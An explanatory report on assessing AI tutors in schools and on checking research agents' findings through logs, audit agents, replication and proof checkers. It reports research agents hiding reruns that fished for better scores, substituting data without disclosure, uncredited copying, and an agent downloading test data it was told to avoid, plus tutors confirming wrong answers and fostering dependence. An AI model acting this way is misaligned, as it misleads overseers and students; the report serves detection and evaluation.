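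Companies were to start designing and testing tools with schools in summer 2026, under teacher supervision, and the government aims to make the successful ones available nationally in 2027. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was running the programme jointly with the DfE. As of that month, it was unclear which department would take over its share of the work, and the government had not decided whether the tools would be chatbots or how closely teachers would have to supervise them.

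Supervision is the biggest gap in the plan. Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior official, told MPs that the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support", and that nobody expected rows of pupils at screens in lessons. But teachers are to supervise the tests. If a teacher is present during the trial and absent afterwards, the trial measures a different deployment from the one most pupils will get. On the four-step scale of autonomy, a tutor used at home acts and reports later, even if a teacher supervised its trial. The AI unit plans for use both inside and outside the classroom, so the trials could still cover both. An assessor should ask for separate results from home use.

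The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, made a similar objection in June. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, said that teachers' help with the design doesn't guarantee that any educator will be involved when a child uses the tool. Its president, John Nichols, doubted that one teacher could look closely at every interaction, and asked what would happen if a child told the tool about abuse or some other danger. The association also wanted smaller tests before a national rollout, and worried that the scheme targets disadvantaged pupils. Its members have an interest in objecting, since a free AI tutor competes with them. Even so, the question about a child in danger needs an answer before any pupil uses such a tool alone at home, because a child may need help days before a teacher reads the log.

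Opposition grew during the autumn. On 28 September, Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter titled "Pause the rollout of AI-mediated tutoring in England" on the social network Mastodon.

### What the minister's statement covers

In November an education minister, Paul Waugh, seemed to go further than a pause when he answered a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm in schools. Tes reported his reply under the headline *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Taken literally, the headline would rule out general chatbots, study modes and most curriculum tutors, including any conversational tool from the government's own programme.

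Waugh more likely meant general-purpose chatbots, since the tutoring programme continues and the question was about an unregulated market. Two weeks earlier, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), Waugh said schools wanted to be certain that the products they buy are safe, and that the government was working on a code of practice for them. Waugh is therefore probably not planning to ban all educational technology.

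This is an inference, though, and the word "chatbot" leaves it uncertain because a curriculum tutor can be a chatbot too. A school shouldn't treat the remark as a ban on supervised tutors or as permission to use any product whose supplier avoids the word. It needs written guidance that defines the tools by what they do.

### New York, Los Angeles and Google's opt-out

In September 2026, New York City's school system imposed a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI tools in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's school system introduced its own restrictions.

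Campaigners had sought longer and broader restrictions than New York City's one-year moratorium, which leaves out high schools. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Fairplay, a child advocacy group in Boston, was leading more than 250 experts and organisations in calling for a five-year moratorium across the United States and Canada. It would cover all student-facing generative AI products from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school, and any product that failed safety tests during the pause would face a permanent ban. Campaigners also planned a rally at New York's City Hall to call for a two-year ban in the city's public schools.

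The term "student-facing" also limits what a moratorium covers. It clearly includes a curriculum tutor that pupils use themselves and excludes teachers' lesson-planning tools. It is unclear whether it includes an assistant whose drafts only a human tutor sees, though some of the AI's words may reach the child unchanged. School rules can also do little about pupils using a general chatbot on their phones at home or having an agent do their homework there.

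A separate dispute with Google concerns schools that opt out of its AI features. It matters to an assessor because suppliers can add AI to software that a school already uses for documents, email or search, without anyone having decided to deploy a tutor. When a supplier offers an opt-out, the assessor should find out who controls the setting, whether it covers every pupil account, what else stops working when the school opts out, and whether an update can turn the features back on.

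### Access and restriction

The case for allowing AI tutors in schools rests on unequal access to private tutoring. In England it can cost thousands of pounds a year, and wealthier pupils are far more likely to have it. For a pupil whose family can't pay, the alternative to an AI tutor is often no tutor, or a general chatbot that just gives the answer. Barring a well-designed tutor from school doesn't stop pupils from using that chatbot, and may even make them more likely to use it, because the school has offered them nothing better.

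The government supports this case with evidence that private tutoring can speed up learning by up to five months, but that evidence comes from human tutors and leaves open whether an AI system can do the same. Acland-Hood described the early evidence on AI tutors as "quite promising" and promised to drop the idea if it doesn't work. Other experts were more cautious and told Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, that the evidence was "in its infancy". Trials that test students without AI help are the way to settle this, and their results so far are mixed.

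The case for restricting AI tutors rests partly on the lack of evidence about their effects. Tollon and Wieczorek told MPs in *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)* that schools normally pilot and evaluate changes to teaching before adopting them widely, but that AI tutors are spreading because of commercial claims and enthusiasm. They also say there are no long-term studies of how sustained learning with AI affects children's thinking and emotions, and argue that damage to a child's sense of self or capacity for relationships would be hard to reverse. The campaign page *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* also cites risks to mental health and privacy, and objects that some schools have introduced products without parents' consent.

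Both Bauckham and the American campaigners compare AI with smartphones, which schools let in long before they understood the effects. The comparison is a good reason to collect evidence early, but it can't show that a teacher-activated algebra tutor is as harmful as a phone full of social media. Teachers' impressions are also limited evidence. In the NEU survey, two-thirds of secondary teachers agreed that AI had reduced pupils' critical thinking, compared with 28% of primary teachers. This may be because older pupils use AI more and lose more critical thinking as a result, or because secondary teachers see more essays they suspect were written with AI.

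England's programme partly answers the objection about piloting because it tests before it rolls out. But it can't show long-term effects by the national rollout in 2027, because a tool that enters schools in summer 2026 will have at most about a year and a half of results by then. Disadvantaged pupils have the most to gain from a good tutor, but they may also be more exposed to a bad one if they have no private tutor or other adult at home who can spot a wrong explanation.

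Access therefore makes most sense for older pupils revising familiar material with a teacher present, because someone can catch mistakes and turn the tool off. The case is much weaker for young children working alone, and a temporary bar is reasonable for them. But a city that runs no trials during a moratorium will face the same choice afterwards, with newer products. Fairplay's proposal at least includes safety testing during the pause.

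### Describing a tutor's deployment

An assessor should record six facts about a tutoring agent. The table fills them in for one invented algebra tutor in two settings.

| Fact | In a Year 9 lesson | At home in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 13 to 14 | 13 to 14, though a younger sibling may borrow the login |
| Subject | Algebra that the class has already studied | Algebra, including topics the class hasn't reached |
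| Supervision | The teacher turns it on, walks round the room and can read any chat | No adult is watching; the teacher gets a summary next day, and a named person receives urgent alerts |
| Memory | The tutor clears each chat when the lesson ends | The tutor keeps a list of the pupil's mistakes all term |
| Account access | School login; the tutor can open the exercise bank and nothing else | The same login, on a family laptop where other software may have wider access |
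| Unrestricted mode | None in the tutor; the school network blocks general chatbots | None in the tutor; a general chatbot is one browser tab away |

Only the product's memory setting differs between the two columns, yet evidence from the lesson would support very few conclusions about its use at home.

Memory means whatever the tutor keeps about a student between sessions. It helps the tutor choose the next exercise, but it also preserves the tutor's mistakes about the student. If the tutor wrongly records in October that a student can't factorise, it may set easy work until Christmas. The assessor should note what the tutor stores, for how long, and whether a teacher can correct it.

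Account access covers everything the agent can open or change with the student's login. A tutor needs permission to read an assignment to give relevant help, but it should not normally have permission to submit one, because it could then complete the coursework itself, whatever its supplier intended.

An assessor can find an unrestricted mode most easily by looking for it as a student would. They can log in with a student account, search the menus for another mode, ask the tutor for the answer instead of hints, and then try again with a personal account on the same device. If any of these works, the description should record the less restricted version, because some students will find it within a week.

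## Checking a research agent's findings

An assessor can use the deployment description to identify what a research agent could get wrong. Seven checks cover most of what is needed to find out whether it did. The first five use the agent's paper and the records behind it. The last two, reproducing the result and running a new experiment, take far more resources, so it makes sense to leave them until a finding has passed the others.

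Most of the evidence about these checks comes from machine learning and data analysis, where the whole experiment is a program and can leave a complete record. Records of laboratory work with robots and reagents will have gaps, so the last two checks will matter more there.

### Sources, data and code

The assessor opens the source for every claim that matters and looks for the sentence or number that supports it. An invented reference is easy to catch because it leads nowhere or to a different paper. Catching a real paper that supports less than the agent claims takes longer, because someone has to read it. For example, the agent may report a result in mice as a result in patients. A relevant source that the agent left out is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing in the report itself is wrong.

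Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that agents left out sources when it asked them to invent a new way of training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that no agent came close to matching that technique. The agents' write-ups barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that their methods came from it. The training data of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, probably included the published technique. The model searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation, derived its method from a partial copy, and never mentioned the technique.

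Someone could check every reference in a write-up like that and find nothing wrong. Detecting the copying requires a log of the agent's reasoning or a reader who knows the field. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 research systems report any method for checking that an idea is new.

Next, the assessor confirms that the data and code in the record are the ones the paper describes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on the second version of the AI Scientist and on Agent Laboratory, two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to paper. They invented a task so that neither system would have seen it before. In the task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. They supplied the data and a script to load it.

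The AI Scientist nevertheless cut down the data or made up its own in five of 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in two of 20. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed this, and some of the AI Scientist's papers didn't either. In one case, the reason recorded in the log was to speed up training or prototyping.

The scores revealed the substitution because they were too high. Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a method that applied the rule perfectly should have scored about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three runs. On a real problem, nobody knows the highest achievable score, so an inflated score looks like a discovery. The assessor can still detect a substitution by comparing the number of examples the program loaded with the number given in the paper.

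Data and code that match the paper may still be unsuitable for answering its question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low. As a result, the tested model couldn't return any answer in 22% of the runs, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Reading a few of the failed outputs would have exposed the mistake, so an assessor should always check some raw results as well as the summary.

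### Leaks, metrics and unreported attempts

Machine-learning researchers set aside part of their data as a test set, which they use once, at the end, to measure how well a method works on unseen examples. If information from the test set leaks into development, the final score no longer measures performance on unseen examples. A log may show the leak directly, for example by recording that a training program opened the test file.

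Luo and colleagues found no run in which either system trained on the test data, but they did find a subtler leak in how the systems choose between their own experiments. Both systems run several candidates, score them and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best results in training and on validation data (the portion set aside for making such choices) now had the worst test score. A sound selection process would still pick that candidate.

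Before the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the best training and validation results 82% of the time. Afterward, it did so only 31.5% of the time, and its picks of the worst candidate rose from none to 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. A system that selects this way will report inflated scores even if it never trains on test examples. The paper would look normal, but the log would show a test score recorded before the decision it influenced.

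The laboratory also needs to write down and date its metric for success before the agent starts, so that the assessor only has to compare that note with the paper. The paper fails this check if it uses a metric that nobody planned, or if it reports one metric when the log contains several.

Luo and colleagues gave the two systems a choice of equally valid metrics and corrupted the test labels so that results would score worse on one than on the other. Neither system consistently chose the metric with the better score. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape-based metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including those where the corruption had lowered that metric's score. When the colour-based metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist often reported something else. These results don't suggest that the systems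 selected metrics for their scores, but readers still get a metric chosen for no good reason.

The same applies to the choice of test. When Luo and colleagues showed the AI Scientist the best known score on each of 20 datasets, the share of its picks from the easiest of five groups of datasets rose from 18% to 47%.

The fifth check is whether the record includes every attempt. Suppose an agent runs 20 analyses on data with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, but a reader who sees only the positive result would put the risk at 5%.

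Epoch's agents did something close to this. When they couldn't improve on the baseline, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An assessor with the log could see the many nearly identical runs and compare their number with the number in the paper.

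Some systems make their findings easier to check. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that logs every experiment with its outcome and keeps a list of failed directions. Before accepting an improvement small enough to be noise, the agents repeat the run with a second random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. This filters out many lucky runs, but it does not catch coding errors that affect the result whatever the seed.

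Outsiders often can't make this check. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the systems they examined release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The code alone doesn't show an assessor which of its possible actions an agent took. A laboratory should ask for a sample trace before buying an agent.

### What the logs add to the paper

Luo and colleagues measured how access to a project's logs and code affects an LLM's ability to detect flaws in the research. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws: a badly chosen test, a data leak, a misused metric and selection made after seeing the results. Half of each set contained the flaw. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the flawed projects, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

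| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Verdicts based on the paper alone were about as accurate as random guessing, which would be right half the time. Accuracy improved most for data leaks, from 45.5% to 80%, because the leak is usually visible in the code.

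The 74% figure may overstate how well the detector would do in a real review. Data leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The detector's instructions also named the flaw to look for and gave rules for spotting it, which a reviewer of a real paper wouldn't have. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and current models should do better with the same logs. They are unlikely to do much better with the paper alone, because a paper that leaves out the discarded runs doesn't contain the evidence.

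False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers have a given flaw. A detector with the rates in the right-hand column would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 others, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. It could still help an assessor decide what to read first, but its warnings alone wouldn't justify rejecting a paper.

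### DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints

A provenance record has to be created automatically as the work proceeds, because nobody can document 10,000 configurations after an agent has explored them overnight, as Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Mo wants the record to link each conclusion to its analyses and data, so that a change in the data flags everything that depends on it. The record should also include the model's exact version, its prompts and settings, and the date, because a supplier can change a model without telling anyone.

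DiscoveryAgent, a system built mainly at Stanford University and described in November 2026, comes close to this. It works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). A director agent sends queries to other agents that write code or search the literature, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis before the next round. After every query, the software saves a checkpoint that includes the agents' conversations, the results so far and the running report. It also saves each version of the code and data, labelled with the round and query that produced it.

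Audit agents work outside this process. A scientist can ask one where a number came from or why the system dropped an analysis, and it searches the checkpoints for the answer. The usual form can read the record but has no tools to edit it. A second form can also rerun analyses, and it writes the results to a separate folder so nobody mistakes them for the original work.

The checkpoints proved useful when DiscoveryAgent broke the rules. It was running on its own on a task to predict how mutations affect proteins, and had been instructed to stay away from the test data. An audit agent noticed that it was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round in which the download had happened. The team blocked the relevant websites and restarted the run from the end of round five. Without the checkpoint, they would have had to throw away the whole run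 or guess which parts the leak had affected. Queen and colleagues excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the same comparison because it had retrieved the answers from the internet.

They also tested audit agents on planted errors. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then judged every claim against the record. It achieved an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means the checker caught every false claim and flagged no true ones. When it had the report but not the record, it scored 0.268. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and much stronger than the model Luo and colleagues used, but it still did very poorly without the record.

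The same auditor did less well on the records of two other systems. In Kosmos's report, the share of stars with measurements in one colour band had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary they consulted only referred to another file, which held the true value. In the other system's record, every auditor missed that a warning had been deleted about using the same data to choose and evaluate the model. The evidence was in the record but scattered across several experiments. Because a complete record isn't enough, an assessor should pick a few numbers from a report and time how long it takes to trace them back to the data.

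### The fourteenfold result

In Queen and colleagues' best-known result, scientists working with audit agents identified 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand. For this test, the team inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs into a paper about an unfinished run of the protein task. An LLM had proposed the errors, and the team removed those that were too easy or that nobody could find in the time available.

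Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four received the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent. Reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.5 of the inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

The 0.25 average comes from a single error, found by one of four people. One more error found in that group would have halved the ratio from 14 to seven. Even with an audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the errors. A finding counted as "valid" if it matched an inserted error. The audit group reported 33 findings, of which 14 matched, and the scoring doesn't show whether the other 19 were real mistakes in the paper or false alarms.

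The comparison also changes several things at once, because one group had an AI assistant, the checkpoints and software for searching them, while the other had none of these. An ordinary coding agent with access to the code might have found nearly as many errors. A fairer test would add a group with such an agent and have many more than four people per group. The study is still decent evidence that people reviewing an agent's work by hand, in an hour, find almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence of how much an audit agent improves on other kinds of AI help.

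### One model checking another

An audit agent mainly compares a report with a record. If the audited agent made a scientific mistake and reported it faithfully, the report will still match the record. Queen and colleagues note that the 0.965 figure measures whether auditors can find errors in research traces, not whether the science is right.

Audit agents can also find scientific mistakes, at least when an expert works with them. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names. It therefore treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as related, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. An audit after the run found the mistake. In the same study, audit agents helped to show that an apparent link between certain genes and suitability as drug targets weakened once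 the analysis accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene. These cases are encouraging, but nobody has measured how many such mistakes the audits missed.

Models may share blind spots. If the same model writes an analysis and checks it, it will probably miss its own mistaken assumptions. Queen and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a GPT model to look for errors that Claude models had inserted. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

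Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and grades the output by hand against the standard it expects of staff. The November 2026 results, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), suggest that newer models still have trouble judging quality. None of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

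In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That last result matters most for auditing, because an audit agent judges work, much of which will come from models like itself. The tasks came from one small organisation, and a model that judges charts poorly may still judge code well. But the result is a reason to limit AI checkers to questions with definite answers, such as whether the number in the abstract appears in the output file.

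Arguing with an audit agent can help if the reviewer knows the subject. In one of Queen and colleagues' sessions, an audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, a reviewer correctly pointed to a figure that explained it, and the agent withdrew the complaint. A less careful reviewer might just as easily persuade an agent to withdraw a correct complaint.

An approver can test an audit agent before relying on it by using the planted-error method. Someone takes an old report whose facts the laboratory knows well, falsifies 20 claims, and counts how many of them the audit agent finds and how many true claims it flags. This takes an afternoon. Choosing an audit agent from a different developer than the research agent's can also help, though models from different companies often give similar answers, as their very similar hypotheses showed. People have to stay involved too, but their attention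 declines when most of what they check is correct.

### Why one positive result is not enough

A finding can pass all five checks of the record and still be false by chance. How often this happens depends on what share of the tested hypotheses were true.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its tests detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power) and have a 5% false-positive rate. On average, 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and 47.5 of the 950 false ones pass. So 54% of the 87.5 findings that pass are false, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

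In general, if *p* is the share of hypotheses that are true, *w* the power and *a* the false-positive rate, the share of false findings is *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *wp*]. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses had been true, only 6% of the findings would have been false. A scientist who can run only five experiments a year tests the five most plausible ideas. An agent that tests every hypothesis it can generate will usually have a lower *p*, so a larger share of its positive results will be false.

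If another team independently repeats each of the 87.5 tests with new data and the same power and false-positive rate, 32 of the 40 true findings and about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones pass again. The share of false findings among those that pass again falls to 7%.

That calculation assumes that the second team's errors are independent of the first team's. Suppose half of the false findings came from a flaw that the second team repeats, such as a badly calibrated instrument. Those 23.75 will all pass again, and so will 5% of the other false findings. If the second team only reruns the original code on the original data, every finding will pass again, whether it is true or false.

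| | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| After an independent replication | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |
| After a replication that shares the flaw behind half the false findings | 32 | 24.9 | 44% |
| After rerunning the same code on the same data | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |

A rerun is still worth doing because it can show that the reported numbers didn't come from the reported code, but it can't show whether the finding is true. Even so, developers tend to offer reruns. Ding and colleagues looked at nine systems that feed their results back into further work and found that seven only repeat their runs mechanically. The one system whose loop includes an outside check on its results predates LLMs.

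A test can also lose its independence by accident. DiscoveryAgent and an astronomer developed a method for estimating galaxies' distances, and the team then tested it on a separately constructed sample. The sample came from the same sky surveys, and DiscoveryAgent had already used 26.7% of the test galaxies in development. Queen and colleagues knew to check for this overlap, and the results barely changed when they repeated the analysis without those galaxies. An assessor should ask what a replication shares with the original, including the data source, code, instruments and the model that wrote the analysis.

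A failed replication, in which the effect disappears or shrinks to a fraction of its first size, doesn't always mean that the finding was false. In the example, replication misses eight of the 40 true findings by chance alone. A finding may also be narrower than it seemed. DiscoveryAgent reported that "relay genes", which both receive and exert wide control over other genes, are unusually common among genes linked to autoimmune disease. This held in immune cells but not in a line of leukaemia cells. Later tests found no such link in two other non-immune cell lines, which suggests that the effect is real but confined to the immune system.

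### New experiments and the A-Lab

A new experiment tests a finding in a different way. If an agent predicts from existing data that a drug will kill a certain cancer cell, someone can add the drug to those cells and see whether they die. A failed prediction is usually easy to spot because the predicted effect doesn't appear. It is harder to spot when an automated system also interprets the new experiment, as happened at the A-Lab.

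The A-Lab's robots took a little over two weeks to make the dozens of materials that its 2023 paper, since corrected, reported as new. Chemists disputed what the robots had actually made. The system identified its products by shining X-rays at the powder and comparing the resulting pattern with the one theory predicted for the target material. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists went through the products one by one. They argued that the automated analysis of these patterns was unreliable, and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new.

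Much of their argument concerned disorder. The theory behind the predictions assigned each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and many of these disordered versions were already known. An ordered material and its disordered relative can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so software set up to look for the ordered one may well identify it when the sample is actually disordered.

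Running the A-Lab again would have reproduced the result, because the same powders would have given the same patterns and the same software would have interpreted them the same way. Testing the claim required a different measurement, or at least a specialist to check whether a known material fitted the pattern equally well. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that success in such a laboratory depends on trustworthy characterisation, the work of establishing what a sample is. Anyone approving a self-driving laboratory should therefore require a confirming measurement that doesn't depend on the agent's own interpretation.

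### What a proof checker settles

Most of these problems can be avoided in mathematics when an agent writes its proofs in Lean, because a program checks them using fixed rules rather than another model's judgment. The program rejects a wrong step no matter how persuasive it looks.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest example so far of the difference between formal and ordinary proof. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. The other 400 or so still need human readers to check them.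 The share withdrawn is tiny, but it includes only papers whose errors were found within a day.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A valid proof is just as valid if the model failed on 3,600 other problems, so there is no need to check for unreported attempts, leaked test data or metrics chosen late. Checking for unreported attempts is very important in other fields. In a drug study with thousands of unsuccessful attempts, for example, some of the successes would be luck.

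A proof checker can check whether a formal statement follows from the definitions and accepted axioms, but not whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A wrong sign in the middle of a proof will normally make the check fail, but a wrong sign in a definition changes the theorem, and the checker will accept a correct proof of the changed version.

It is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't mean what was intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that looks like the intended one but is true for a trivial reason. A statement can also have conditions that no object satisfies, and then any conclusion follows from them.

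After a computer has checked a proof, a person still has to check the theorem's statement and definitions. This is much less work than checking the proof, because they are usually far shorter. A mathematician who knows the problem reads them line by line and then tests them on familiar cases. If the definitions exclude a standard example, or if no example meets the conditions, the computer has checked a proof of the wrong theorem.

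## Testing what a tutoring agent says to students

A proof checker can confirm that a tutor's algebra is correct, but a tutor can get the algebra right and still teach badly. Suppose a 13-year-old is solving 2(x + 3) = 14, writes 2x + 3 = 14 and gets x = 5.5. The tutor replies that x = 4, because dividing both sides by 2 gives x + 3 = 7, and subtracting 3 gives x = 4. The student guesses that the mistake was in the subtraction. The tutor answers that subtraction slips are common and that 7 − 3 is 4. On the next question, 5(x + 1) = 20, the student writes 5x + 1 = 20, again multiplying only the first term in the brackets.

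Everything the tutor wrote was true, but it gave away the solution and did not identify that the student multiplies only the first term in a bracket. Its remark about subtraction then left the student with a wrong explanation of the mistake. A test that checks only whether each statement is true would pass this exchange.

### Seven kinds of failure

An assessor should count at least seven kinds of failure separately, because different messages bring them out.

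| Failure | Example | What to test with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The tutor states that 2(x + 3) equals 2x + 3 | Ordinary questions from every topic |
| Wrong diagnosis | It blames subtraction for a bracket mistake | Wrong answers with a known cause |
| Confirming a wrong answer | It accepts x = 5.5 | Confident wrong answers mixed with correct ones |
| Giving the solution too early | It solves the equation before the student has tried | Repeated requests for the answer |
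| Discouraging feedback | It calls a question easy after a third failed attempt | Students who are stuck or apologetic |
| Unsafe content | It helps with a dangerous request, or carries on with algebra after a student mentions being hurt at home | Sensitive messages in the middle of a lesson |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | It tells a lonely student that nobody else understands them so well | Messages that treat the tutor as a friend |

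Factual errors may not be the most common problem, though they are the easiest to mark. *EduWild* counted failures in 900 real conversations with chatbots that university teachers had set up. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher had required, and in 10.1% it gave incorrect content. All the users were adults, so the rates in schools could be quite different.

Diagnosing a student's mistake is difficult because one wrong answer can have several causes. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026) gives the example of a wrong past-tense verb. The student may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context or may have overlooked the subject of the sentence, and each problem needs different help. The accuracy of feedback can also depend on the form of the student's work. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested an agent that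 marked handwritten university exams. Its feedback on answers that lost marks was accurate 92.8% of the time overall but only 27.3% of the time on drawings. There were only 11 such drawings, but the gap is large enough that a tutor that accepts photographs of graphs needs a separate test on them.

Schools can't rely on students to report when an AI tutor confirms a wrong answer. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a tutor accepted a student's description of a program when the code did the opposite. The student noticed only after seeing model answers, and dismissed the mistake as "expected" from an AI. Participants in the study usually explained such mistakes away.

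Tutoring agents shouldn't withhold every solution, but *EduWild* found that one chatbot gave answers too early in about 54% of its conversations and another gave too much step-by-step help in 43%. The right amount of help depends on what the student has already tried, so a grader needs to see the earlier messages. England's product standards for schools also cover hints, as well as human-like design, which can encourage dependence.

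### What SafeTutors tested

The most detailed test of these failures comes from Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*. They define 48 specific risks in 11 categories:

- Three concern thinking: whether the student does the reasoning (cognitive), asks for evidence (epistemic) and checks their own work (metacognitive).
- Three concern the lesson: motivation, fit with the student's level and background, and fit with the learning goals.
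- Two concern honesty: shortcuts and cheating, and whether the work is still the student's own.
- The other three are false or misleading content, lack of critical reflection, and an unhealthy relationship with the tutor, which covers excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment.

The tests cover mathematics, physics and chemistry. Hazra and colleagues began with about 500 questions per subject and had a model turn them into risky student messages. In one message, a student who has asked how to make the plastic PVC wants a list of steps without explanation. The resulting test set has 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations of five to eight student messages each.

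The tests covered ten models with downloadable weights, from 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each reply was harmful. The harm rate is the share of replies in a category judged harmful.

In physics, each of the ten open models had a harm rate above 60% on single messages in at least five categories. Hazra and colleagues say this is true of every model they tested, but in their own results GPT-5-mini exceeded 60% in only three categories across all subjects. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Across 33 combinations of subject and category, the 72-billion-parameter version of one model did better than the 7-billion-parameter version in 17, worse in 14 and the same in two.

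These rates are high partly because the definitions are strict. One risk, "weak retrieval practice", is present whenever a reply gives information or a hint without first making the student recall something. Good teachers give such replies several times a lesson. The messages were also written to tempt a tutor into failing, and a filter removed those that seemed harmless, so the results don't measure how often ordinary replies harm students. Most of the models tested also date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those available now.

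### What changes over a long conversation

In the best-known SafeTutors result, the harm rate for one category, the student's relationship with the tutor, rose from 17.7% on single messages to 77.8% in conversations. The paper's summary describes this more broadly as a rise in "pedagogical failures". Averaged over all categories, the harm rate rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. False or misleading content fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

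GPT-5-mini looked much safer than the others on single messages, but it lost most of that advantage in conversations. Its harm rate in the relationship category rose from 9–22% on single messages, depending on the subject, to 88–93% in conversations. A school that tested only first replies would have greatly underestimated this risk.

The comparison doesn't show that length alone caused the change, because the student also became more demanding during the conversations. In one about the price of socks, the student starts by asking for an explanation and ends by begging the tutor to solve the problem. A fairer comparison would also test the final demand as a first message. Hazra and colleagues generated the student's messages in advance, so the student couldn't respond to good teaching. We can therefore learn very little from the low scores for learning during the conversations, which were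 at most about 13%.

Other evidence suggests that a long conversation can affect a tutor's judgment. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked five small models to identify mistakes in tutoring conversations. The models recognised 44% of the correct responses as correct when they saw only the last message, but only 20% when they saw the whole conversation, because they became more likely to report a mistake whether or not there was one. A tutor with this bias would catch more errors but would also tell more students that their correct work was wrong.

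Small risks also add up over a conversation. If a tutor has a 1% chance of failing at each turn, and the turns are independent, about 26% of 30-turn conversations will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

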